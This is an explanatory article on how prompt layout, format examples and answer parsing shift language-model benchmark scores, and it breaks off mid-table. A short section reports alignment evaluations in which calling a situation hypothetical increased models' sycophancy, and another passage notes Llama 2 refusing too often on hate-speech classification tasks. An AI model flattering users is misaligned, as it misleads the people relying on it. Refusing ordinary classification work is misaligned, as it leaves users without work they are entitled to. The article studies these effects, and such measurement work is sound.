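# Prompt format, in-context examples and benchmark scores: how to check that format examples are not teaching the task

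## How a benchmark prompt produces a score, and what an example in it can do

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a procedure for asking a model the questions and marking its responses. The score is usually the percentage the model gets right, and people quote it as a fact about the model, such as "it scores 80% on MMLU", a popular collection of 14,042 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects. But the model rarely gets a question alone. The evaluator puts it in a prompt with other text, which often includes a few sample questions with their answers. Sometimes the samples are there only to show how the answer should be laid out, so that a program can find it. But a sample answer can also show the model how to solve the problem, or pull it towards a particular answer, and then the score partly measures the effect of the samples.

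*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) splits every evaluation into a scenario (the task and its questions), an adaptation (the procedure for getting a general text predictor to answer those questions) and a metric. Examples are part of the adaptation, so an evaluator can change them without changing the questions or the benchmark's name.

### One question, from prompt to score

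Here is a short invented prompt with its parts marked. The model receives the right-hand column as one continuous text.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Solve the problem. |
| Format rule | End with a line that has "Answer:" and then a number. |
| Format example (eggs) | Problem: A box holds 6 eggs. How many eggs are in 4 boxes? 4 × 6 = 24. Answer: 24 |
| Format example (shirt) | Problem: A shirt costs 40 euros after a 20% discount. What did it cost before? 40 is 80% of the old price, and 40 / 0.8 = 50. Answer: 50 |
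| Test question | Problem: A coat costs 90 euros after a 25% discount. What did it cost before? |

The model writes a continuation, called its output. Suppose it writes that 90 is 75% of the old price, divides 90 by 0.75, and ends with "Answer: 120". A program called the parser searches the output for "Answer:" and keeps the number after it. The grader compares that number with the stored answer, 120, and marks the question right. The evaluator repeats this for every question, often with the same examples each time, and averages the marks.

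Most of these parts are ordinary settings in evaluation software. The *Prompt Formats* documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks, lists separate fields for the instruction, the label before the question, the option labels, the text that asks for the answer and the separator between examples. It also shows one question, about the capital of France, in four formats. Two of them include a written format rule, such as that the response should end with "The best answer is" and a letter.

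The wording of the rule also affects how much reasoning the model can write out. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a soft prompt, which asks the model to conclude with "Final answer: X", and a strict prompt, which allows only that line. The same search pattern extracts the answer from responses to both. The paper uses the soft prompt by default because it leaves space for step-by-step reasoning, which improved the answers.

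Benchmarks fix the answer format to avoid what *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls the Key Problem. A correct answer can be phrased in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two phrasings mean the same thing are language models, which are the things under test. Some newer benchmarks use a language model as the grader anyway, having it match a free answer to a reference. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) lists Humanity's Last Exam and BrowserComp among them. With such a grader, an odd layout should lower a model's score much less.

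### Two ways to get an answer out of a model

The coat problem is scored from generated text. The model writes a response, the parser extracts the answer, and the grader compares it with the correct one. Multiple-choice questions can instead be scored without a parser, by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). For a prompt x and a candidate answer y made of tokens y₁ to yₘ, the evaluator adds up the logarithms:

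log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The evaluator adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each option and takes the option with the highest sum as the model's answer. Each extra token lowers the sum, which puts long options at a disadvantage. If the one-token option "iron" gets −2 and a six-token option gets −6, "iron" has the higher sum, but the six-token option has the higher average per token, −1 against −2. Evaluators therefore often divide the sum by the option's length in tokens, characters or bytes. Another correction subtracts the log probability that the answer would have without the question.

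The evaluator also chooses what to score. If the prompt lists the options with letters, the evaluator compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". If the prompt leaves the options out, the evaluator scores the text of each one as a completion of the question. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models on the same questions in both formats, without examples. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with option text. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short scene, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with option text. Adding examples helped more in the format that suited the task less, but even ten examples often failed to close the gap.

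Those are enormous differences for identical questions, and no parser had any part in them. An older case makes the point even more sharply. GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, got 72.4% on a set of easy science questions when Biderman and colleagues scored the option text, and 26.5% when they scored letters, which is about what guessing gives. They put near-random results of this kind down to the model's failure to follow the task and output format. An example that taught it the letter convention could raise its score a lot without teaching it any science. (This is a borderline case for the classification below. It is closest to a parsing effect, since the knowledge was there and the scoring method couldn't get at it.)

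Ranking options by probability requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial developers hide. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) made the usual compromise, ranking options for models with downloadable weights and parsing generated text for closed models. As a result, only the closed models could lose marks for answers that could not be parsed.

### Why the examples are there

Most of the vocabulary comes from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Zero-shot meant the model got an instruction and no solved examples, one-shot meant it got one example, and few-shot meant it got as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. Today few-shot more often means about five. In-context learning happens when examples in the prompt change how a model does a task without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. The gains could be sizeable,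 as on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, where GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

"Learning" may be too strong a word for some of this. The GPT-3 researchers deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or just recognises one it met in training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, keeps their broad definition of in-context learning but notes that practitioners often use the term only when the model appears to learn something new. The broad definition is more useful for checking a benchmark, because the score changes whether the model learns the task or recognises it.

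The same OpenAI paper contains the classic argument for using examples to show format. It describes zero-shot prompts as sometimes "unfairly hard", since a person asked for a table of world records in the 200 metres may not know which columns to include. The difficulty is worse for a base model, which has had only the first stage of training, predicting the next token of a huge body of text, and has not been trained to follow instructions. If the prompt contains only the coat problem, a second problem about a hat is a reasonable continuation, as on a worksheet. If two solved problems come first, the most likely continuation is a solution in the same layout.

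Evaluators have other ways around the problem. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, a benchmark whose answers are lists of facts, score knowledge separately from layout. For one of their measures, they search the model's raw output for each correct item, whether or not the model wrote a proper list. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, dropped base models from their study after preliminary runs in which the models repeated themselves or ignored the instructions.

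Base models usually need examples, but some recent ones are exceptions. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-8B solved 97.65% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K zero-shot and 92.95% with examples, while a small Llama base model improved from 56.71% to 73.92% with examples. A problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was right, so a model could score well even if most of its answers were unreadable. These figures therefore don't show that base models reliably write readable answers without examples.

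Chat models are further trained to follow instructions, and reasoning models are also trained to work through a problem at length before answering. With either, an instruction like "end with a line containing 'Answer:' followed by a number" is usually enough to get the right format. Examples can even hurt. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) repeats advice to avoid few-shot prompts with that reasoning model because they lower its performance on complex tasks, and OpenAI has published reasons for preferring zero-shot prompts. So using examples only to show the format needs a justification for current models that it did not need in 2020.

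### Format examples, demonstrations, and three effects on the score

A format example is a sample answer, with or without a question, that the evaluator puts in the prompt only to show how the final answer must be written. A demonstration is a solved example that helps the model do the task itself. Because the first is defined by the evaluator's purpose and the second by its effect on the model, an example intended only to show the format can also be a demonstration.

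In the invented prompt, the egg problem demonstrates almost only the format, since any model worth testing on discounts can already multiply 4 by 6. The shirt problem shows the same "Answer:" line, but it also contains the exact method for solving the coat problem. Researchers often want examples to teach both the format and the task. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), a study of extracting structured facts from accident reports, lists the boundaries between categories, how finely to divide the facts, and the expected output format among the things that demonstrations can illustrate.

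When adding or changing examples moves a score, the movement can come about in three ways.

A parsing effect is a change in score that occurs because the parser can read more or fewer of the answers. Without examples, a model might finish the coat problem with "so it used to cost 120 euros, and the buyer saves 30". The parser finds no "Answer:" line, so the grader marks a correct solution wrong. With examples, the model adds the line and is marked correct, though it solved the problem both times. Cheng and colleagues found this effect on GSM8K. Their prompt told models to put the final answer in a box, but common evaluation programs took the last number in the output instead, and in one case recorded a boxed 6 as 12. Few-shot prompts had scored higher than zero-shot ones, but once the researchers made the parser read the box, zero-shot prompts scored higher.

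A pattern effect occurs when the model copies answers, labels or positions from the examples. The coat problem looks a lot like the shirt problem, so a weak model may just write 50. With lettered options, an unbalanced set of example answers can also distort the score. If four of five examples have the answer A, a model that leans towards A gains marks where A is right and loses them elsewhere. Partly to avoid this, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) chose five examples per task by hand for *OLMES*, a proposed standard for running benchmarks, and balanced them across the possible answers.

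In the demonstration effect, the examples teach the task, so the model solves more questions. A common mistake on the coat problem is to add 25% back to 90, which gives 112.50. A model that makes this mistake zero-shot, but answers 120 after seeing the division in the shirt example, has picked up a method from the prompt. After correcting the grading so that readability could no longer explain a gain, Cheng and colleagues still saw significant improvements from eight examples in older or very small models such as LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, but not in the stronger Qwen2.5 models of 2024. Replacing the examples with altered or empty ones tests more directly whether a gain comes from readability or demonstration.

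The effects can occur together and cancel out, so similar scores with and without examples don't prove that the examples did nothing. In that study, LLaMA3.1-8B answered only one more GSM8K question correctly with eight examples than with none. But it got 92 questions wrong only in the zero-shot run and 91 others wrong only in the eight-shot run, which makes 183 discordant questions, ones it answered correctly under one prompt but not the other.

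An evaluator can therefore learn very little from whether the total score changes. When a score changes with the examples, the evaluator needs to know which effect changed it and whether the score still measures what the benchmark is meant to measure.

A demonstration effect is a fault only if the evaluator presents the score as zero-shot or says the examples are there only to show the format. Some benchmarks are meant to measure learning from examples. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) replaces the labels in a sentiment-classification task with "foo" and "bar". No instruction in the prompt explains what "foo" means, so the model has to work it out from the examples, and a large demonstration effect is the desired result. MMLU has come with a fixed set of five examples from the start, and a score reported as five-shot doesn't mislead readers about the help the model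 had.

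## Experiments that change layout and wording

The most direct way to find out how much a prompt matters is to change the text around a benchmark's questions while keeping the questions and answers the same. Researchers score a model with the benchmark's usual prompt, called the base prompt, and again with perturbed prompts, which each make a specified change, such as replacing a colon with a dash or "excludes" with "lacks". In the first large experiments, on models from 2022 and 2023, such changes moved some scores by dozens of points. Layout changes alone affect recent commercial models much less, but typos and some rewordings still lower their scores by several points.

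### Punctuation, spacing and capitals

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built FormatSpread, a program that searches equivalent prompt layouts for those in which a model scores best and worst. To define which layouts are equivalent, they treat a prompt as a series of fields, each with a label (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for the text. FormatSpread can change the capitals in the label, the separator, the gap between fields and the numbering of the options. For example, "Passage: … Answer: …" can become "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …", and options A and B can become I and II, with any mention of "A or B" in the instruction changed to match. FormatSpread can't swap a label for another word or rearrange the fields.

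Every prompt contained an instruction and one or five solved examples. For each task, the researchers kept the same examples in the same order but rewrote them in each layout they tested. So every prompt showed where the answer goes at least once before the test question.

Across ten random layouts for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the median spread, or gap between the best and worst score, was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023. One task asked whether a passage contained a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Accuracy was 4.3% with the field names "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% when the researchers removed the two colons. Guessing would give 25% if the four answers were equally common, so confusion alone doesn't explain the 4.3%. That score would fit a model that picks one rare answer nearly every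 time.

Ten layouts are a small sample of the possible ones, but testing hundreds on every question is expensive. FormatSpread therefore treats the search like a gambler's choice between slot machines with unknown odds, and uses a method called Thompson sampling:

1. For each layout, the program keeps a probability distribution over its true accuracy. This is a Beta(α, β) distribution, which at the start is centred on the accuracy of the original layout, except in extreme cases.
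2. It draws one random value from each distribution and picks the layout with the highest draw.
3. It tests that layout on a small batch of new questions. After s right and f wrong answers, the distribution becomes Beta(α + s, β + f).
4. It repeats this until it has used half its budget, then looks for the worst layout in the same way, picking the lowest draw each time.

The search gives more questions to promising layouts and soon stops testing unpromising ones. With 320 layouts and 51,200 answers, it came within one point of the true spread, compared with four points when the questions were divided evenly. The same kind of search found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. For LLaMA-2-70B with one example, the median was 17.1 and the maximum 87.6, so using a larger model did not prevent large spreads.

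How well a layout worked for one model was a weak guide to how well it worked for another. Sclar and colleagues compared pairs of layouts to see whether the same one scored higher for two models. It did in 57% of pairs for LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, and in 61% for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, where chance would give 50%. Using the same layout for two models therefore doesn't make the comparison fair. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least two in another.

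Later open models had the same weakness. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports MMLU scores for prompts using about 30 single-character separators. Llama-3.1-70B scored 80.2% with an exclamation mark and 64.2% with a closing bracket. Gemma-2-9B's scores ranged from 30.8% to 60.2%. The best separator was somewhat consistent across models, with the exclamation mark scoring highest for three of the four.

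### Rewording the instruction

There are many more ways to phrase an instruction than to punctuate it. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and checked the results by hand, which left about 200 valid versions per task. They added 14 tasks with instructions that people had rewritten after the models were trained, so the rewritten instructions couldn't have been in the training data. They tested 20 models in total.

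To see whether different instructions ranked the models alike, they calculated Kendall's W for each task. Suppose m instructions each rank n models. Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks of model i, and R̄ is the average of those sums:

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

If every instruction gives the same ranking, the sums lie as far apart as possible and W is 1. If the rankings have nothing in common, the sums are nearly equal and W is close to 0. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks.

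The models did so badly on the harder tasks that the researchers added an example of the answer format to every instruction for those tasks. The examples may have helped stabilise the rankings, but the comparison was not controlled, because the tasks were different and the researchers had also dropped the five smallest models.

Some of the edits were tiny. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46. Ending one instruction with a colon instead of a full stop raised Nous-Hermes from 4% to 65%, while the same edit to another instruction lowered Alpaca-13B from 61% to 19%. Alpaca's drop counts against the explanation that older models take a final colon as a sign that the answer comes next.

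Each score came from 100 sampled questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of five points. Sampling error alone would have changed the order of some closely matched models, but changes of 40 or 60 points are too large for sampling error to explain.

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing a format instruction. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, asking each question 100 times per prompt. The base prompt ended by telling the model to write "The correct answer is" and then its answer. Without that line, the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o-mini. But when a question needed only 51 correct runs to pass, one model lost 1.5 points and the other gained 1.5, and neither change was statistically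 significant.

The rule seems to have made the models more consistent without changing the answers they usually gave. But a slightly lower parse rate could also produce this pattern, because at the strictest threshold a single unreadable response in 100 makes the model fail the question.

The researchers also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 points between the two prompts on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These changes largely cancelled out over the whole benchmark. The two prompts had identical shares of questions with 100 correct runs, and the four-point difference at the 51-run threshold was not significant. Tone therefore has large effects on GPT-4o's accuracy on particular questions, but these effects are unpredictable and barely show in the totals.

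### Rewording the question

Some experiments rewrite the question itself. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on three benchmarks without in-context examples. They used Llama-3.3-70B to make two new versions of each item. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but changed the grammatical structure, for instance from active to passive. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 points, and changing the grammatical structure lowered it by 1.64. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 86.1% to 76.4% with synonyms.

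Some of that loss probably comes from damaged questions. In the paper's example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Two wrong options, "Homeostatic regulation" and "Expectancy-value", became "Equilibrium regulation" and "Anticipation-benefit". A student who knew the original technical terms well might hesitate over the new ones. The rewriting model made these changes even though its prompt included an instruction to preserve such terms. Changes in grammar don't alter the vocabulary, so 1.64 points is the better estimate of sensitivity to phrasing alone.

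The rankings hardly changed on MMLU. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.98 with synonyms and 0.99 with new grammar. If every model loses about nine points, the order stays the same. On the other two benchmarks, which use reading comprehension and open clinical questions, τ was between 0.87 and 0.93.

Scores on MMLU fell more for larger models, with a correlation of 0.84 between the drop and the logarithm of model size. Kostić and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that larger models are more robust. But the smallest models' scores had almost no room to fall. Llama-3.2-1B started at 25.7%, about what guessing gives with four options, and fell by 0.9 points. On the reading benchmark, where even small models start well above zero, scores tended to fall less for larger models.

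### The widest gap and the usual one

The headline figure from this research is usually the largest spread, which depends heavily on how many prompts the researchers try. If a model's score varies randomly from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of one point, the expected gap between best and worst is about 1.1 points with two prompts, 3.1 with ten and nearly 6 with 320, although the model is equally sensitive in each case. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 layouts would raise the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks.

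The standard deviation is a better guide than the spread to how much a score might vary when an evaluator picks one prompt at random. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* reports a spread of 16 points but a standard deviation of 4.1 for Llama-3.1-70B, and a spread of 29 points but a standard deviation of 6.0 for Gemma-2-9B.

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of 250 million model outputs, has the most extreme range of scores. On HellaSwag, the open model OLMo scored anywhere from 1% to 99%, depending on the prompt. Earlier studies mostly changed one thing at a time, while *DOVE* combines six kinds of option numbering, seven separators, six option orders, 13 phrasings and either zero or five solved examples. That makes 6 × 7 × 6 × 13 × 2 = 6,552 prompts for each of 7,800 questions from well-known multiple-choice benchmarks.

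A range like that reflects the experiment's design more than the effect of punctuation. One of the option orders puts the correct answer first in every question, so a model that always picks the first option would score 100% with that order and close to 0% with an order that never puts the correct answer first. OLMo's range could come largely from this kind of position bias, which is a real weakness, though a normal benchmark with mixed answer positions would mostly hide it.

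Averages over the other settings are more informative. When Habba and colleagues averaged this way, Mistral-7B's best and worst phrasings differed by 8 points. They also found that with MMLU's original wording, Mistral scored more than one standard deviation above its own average in 35 of the 57 subjects.

### Written answers and option probabilities

The scoring method can matter as much as the layout. Sclar and colleagues got their main results by ranking the probabilities of the answer options. When they instead had the models write an answer and compared its beginning with the correct one, the median spread was between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. On the stereotype task, the change in scoring reversed which layout did better. With written answers, the version with colons scored 61.2% and the version without them 33.2%, although the version with colons had done very badly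 when the options were ranked.

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison on newer models in *When Punctuation Matters*. They tested eight open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 52 tasks, using ten layouts and the same two examples throughout. For all eight models, accuracy varied more across layouts when they wrote their answers than when they were scored on option probabilities. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation was 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with option probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 5.5 and 3, and average accuracy was 63% with both methods.

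Gemma's result is hard to explain by a change in the model's knowledge. If the option it ranks as most probable barely depends on the layout but its written answer does, the problem arises between selecting an answer and writing it in the expected form. Results like this support the view that much of the reported sensitivity is a grading artefact. However, ranking probabilities doesn't remove the sensitivity, as the fall to 4.3% on the stereotype task showed.

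### Larger and newer models

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of their tasks. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A few tasks still had spreads of 8 to 10 points. When the researchers asked each question in several layouts and took the most common answer, the average spread fell to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3.

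*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It runs existing benchmarks with four groups of changes. Word-level changes include typos, split words and extra spaces. Padding puts characters such as quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. Paraphrasing rewords the text. Of the altered items the researchers had judged, 99.8% still contained everything needed to answer. The table gives the loss in percentage points from the worst change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks run without in-context examples.

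| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Typos and broken words lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, which supports Romanou and colleagues' conclusion that commercial models are about as sensitive as open ones. The conclusion does not hold for padding, the group closest to FormatSpread's changes. Padding lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than 2 points and the two 8-billion-parameter models' scores by 16 and 22. A stray line break is therefore less of a concern when evaluating a strong model than the older literature suggests. GPT-5's loss from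 paraphrasing was unusually large, since no other model in the table lost much more than a point.

Both commercial models date from 2025 and had to answer with a letter in these tests. When Romanou and colleagues also let Claude Opus 4.5 reason in writing before answering, its accuracy rose, but three damaging word-level changes still lowered it by an average of 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without written reasoning.

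A single change to the prompt also altered the ranking of the six open models compared in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between nearly equal models, so the rank correlations are more informative. The correlation with the original order was between 0.63 and 0.67 when the researchers padded prompts with quotation marks or line breaks, and between 0.87 and 0.91 when they split words or added spaces around punctuation.

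Other recent results show hardly any effect. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models answered 97% to 99% of questions from the American law school admission test correctly, whether they had no extra prompt, an expert persona or a constrained answer format. Statistical tests confirmed that the differences were negligible, although these models had only one to three points left to gain. The differences weren't significant for small models either, but the same tests couldn't rule out an effect that mattered.

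### Dividing the variance between questions and prompts

A drop in the average doesn't show how many individual answers changed. Brittlebench therefore also measures how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the questions and how much from the prompts.

Let Y be 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let pᵢ be the share of prompts under which the model gets question i right. If the model gets a question always right or always wrong, the prompt has no influence on it. If pᵢ is 0.5, the prompt has as much influence as it can. The total variance is the sum of two terms:

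Var(Y) = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term is question difficulty and the second is prompt sensitivity. Suppose a model answers four questions under ten prompts each. It always gets two right and one wrong, and it gets the last one right under five prompts. The shares of correct answers are 1, 1, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.625. Their variance is 0.172, and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625. The total is 0.234, and the prompt accounts for 27% of it.

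Romanou and colleagues report a prompt share of about half for most of the open models and more than 25% for the commercial ones. A model can have a large share while its average score barely changes, if as many answers turn right as turn wrong, so a share of 50% does not mean that half the score comes from the prompt.

The share also includes ordinary randomness. The researchers ran each prompt once, and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they describe their figure as an upper bound. Guessing also inflates the share. A model that guessed afresh under every prompt would have nearly the same pᵢ for all questions, and almost all its variance would count as prompt sensitivity. This may partly explain why the share was above half on GPQA, which is very hard for the smaller models. Romanou and colleagues prefer a different explanation for the high shares on GPQA and MMLU: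 many models have reached similar levels on these benchmarks, so robustness is the difference that remains.

### Evaluations of behaviour

All the benchmarks so far have correct answers, whereas alignment evaluations measure behaviour such as honesty and usually have another language model judge the responses. In July 2026 a small team spent five days testing whether rephrasing prompts also changes the results of these evaluations. They had GPT-4o-mini generate 26 variations of prompts from three evaluations, covering honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and ran the variations on 14 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8.

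Most of the changes had no consistent effect. Changes that raised a score for one model lowered it for another, and the effects were not consistently smaller for stronger models or milder edits. The exception was presenting the situation as hypothetical, which consistently increased sycophancy. The increase was larger for weaker models, mainly because of the older Llama models. The other variations still affected sycophancy, since almost every model's score changed more between variations than between repeated runs of the same prompt. This was less clear for honesty and persuasion.

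Each evaluation had only two or three original prompts, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about other prompts. Calling a situation hypothetical also arguably changes the meaning, since a person might reasonably answer a hypothetical question differently but shouldn't change their answer because a colon is missing.

### Why the scores moved

These experiments show that changing the prompt changed the score, but they mostly can't show how. *The Wording Effect* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier studies for reporting changed outputs without showing which kind of edit was responsible. Its tool, BenchDrift, reports the worst, original and best accuracy over many checked rewordings and traces each to a particular edit. This helps, but an evaluator who knows that a dash caused a drop in accuracy still doesn't know whether the dash made answers unreadable, biased the model towards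 one option, or made it worse at the task.

For written answers, Sclar and colleagues compared accuracy with the share of outputs that matched any valid option, right or wrong. The correlation was between 0.64 and 0.76 for the LLaMA-2 models and above 0.93 for the Falcon models. Falcon's low scores therefore tended to coincide with outputs that matched no valid option, which looks like a parsing effect. But the correlation was calculated across 53 tasks, so it partly reflects differences between tasks. A model that fails to follow the question may also produce invalid output and be unable to solve the task.

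A method called batch calibration points to a different cause. It averages the log probability that a model gives each label over a batch of questions, and subtracts that average before choosing an answer. This removes a general preference for one label and adds no knowledge. Seleznyov and colleagues found that it significantly reduced the spread for six of their eight models, so part of the layout effect was probably a shift in which label the model favoured. (The method has a cost. It pushes the answers towards an even mix of labels, and it suffered more than the alternatives when one label was correct 90% of the time.)

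The most relevant result on format examples comes from DOVE, where prompts with five solved examples consistently gave a narrower range of scores than prompts with none, though the range was still above 20 points on all the datasets that Habba and colleagues plotted. They recommend adding examples where possible. But the examples were real questions and answers from each benchmark's training data, so they could have steadied the scores by showing the answer format, by teaching the task, or by giving the model a pattern to copy. DOVE's grading makes these explanations harder to separate because it assigns every response to the option closest in meaning, even a rambling response that contains no answer.

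## Separating unreadable answers from wrong ones

Of the possible explanations, a parsing effect is the easiest to check, because the evidence is in the outputs. An evaluator who has saved them can read the answers marked wrong, or regrade the same outputs under a different rule. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, calls this regrading re-scoring and distinguishes it from re-generation, in which the model answers again under changed conditions. Re-scoring isolates the effect of the grading rule exactly, because the outputs stay the same.

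### Strict and tolerant grading

Strict grading accepts an answer only if it is in the required form, while tolerant grading accepts any clear statement of it. In the coat problem, "so it used to cost 120 euros" has no "Answer:" line, so only a tolerant grader accepts it.

An evaluator who grades the outputs from two prompts both ways can split the score change in two. Let S₀ and S₁ be the strict scores without and with examples, and T₀ and T₁ the tolerant scores:

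S₁ − S₀ = (T₁ − T₀) + [(T₀ − S₀) − (T₁ − S₁)]

T₀ − S₀ is the score lost to formatting errors without examples, and T₁ − S₁ is the score lost to them with examples, so the part in square brackets is the parsing effect. If examples raise the strict score from 60% to 75% and the tolerant score from 72% to 76%, the parsing effect is 12 − 1 = 11 points. Only the other 4 points could come from the examples helping the model solve the questions, or from copying.

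Strict grading is right when the format is part of the task, for example when another program has to read the output. Berriche and colleagues checked their eight benchmarks and found that none was meant to test whether a model follows a format.

An unreadable output isn't always the model's fault. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) accounts for all 1,440 responses that ten models gave in a test of scene understanding, where the answer had to be in JSON, a structured data format:

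| Type of response | Number |
|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 897 |
| Repairable by fixed rules, such as correcting the syntax | 269 |
| Otherwise unreadable | 121 |
| Cut off before the end | 72 |
| Error from the service running the model | 81 |

A strict parser would reject 543 of these responses. Almost half of those contain a recoverable answer, and 81 contain no answer from the model. Counting service errors as wrong answers can badly distort a score. Berriche and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a benchmark that allowed five tokens of output, because the service required a limit of at least 16 and rejected every request. The 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the right option. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

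### Following each answer from one category to another

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, developed a more detailed method for classification tasks, in which the model has to choose from a fixed set of labels. They sort every output into one of three categories:

- **Outside the label set.** The model gives an answer that is not a permitted label, such as "neutral" when the only labels are "positive" and "negative".
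- **Unrecognised form.** The model means a permitted label but writes it in a way the parser doesn't know, such as "no-entailment" when the parser's list has only "non-entailment" and "not entail".
- **Recognised form.** The parser can read the label. Only these answers can count as right.

The researchers ran each question without examples and again with five solved examples, then recorded how its category changed. In the formulas below, N is the number of questions, and R(a → b) is the number that moved from category a to category b and whose answer was right when it was in a recognised form.

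Label-space gain = [R(outside → recognised) − R(recognised → outside)] / N

Format gain = [R(unrecognised → recognised) − R(recognised → unrecognised)] / N

Discrimination gain = (wrong answers that became right − right answers that became wrong) / N

The discrimination gain covers only questions with a recognised answer both times. An invented test of 100 questions shows how the gains add up:

| Without examples → with examples | Questions | Right without | Right with | Contribution |
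|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside → recognised | 12 | 0 | 8 | Label space +8 |
| Recognised → outside | 2 | 1 | 0 | Label space −1 |
| Unrecognised → recognised | 10 | 0 | 7 | Format +7 |
| Recognised → unrecognised | 1 | 1 | 0 | Format −1 |
| Recognised → recognised | 75 | 52 | 54 | Discrimination +2 |
| Total | 100 | 54 | 69 | +15 |

Accuracy rises by 15 points, with 7 from label space, 6 from format and 2 from discrimination. The 2 points from discrimination could be the net result of eight answers becoming right and six becoming wrong.

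Long and colleagues applied the method to four instruction-following models from 2023 and nine classification tasks. The table gives the average gains in percentage points. Llama 2's averages cover only seven tasks because it refused too often on two hate-speech tasks. The first three columns of gains are for randomly chosen examples, and the last is for examples chosen for their similarity to the test question.

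| Model | Label space | Format | Discrimination | Discrimination, similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
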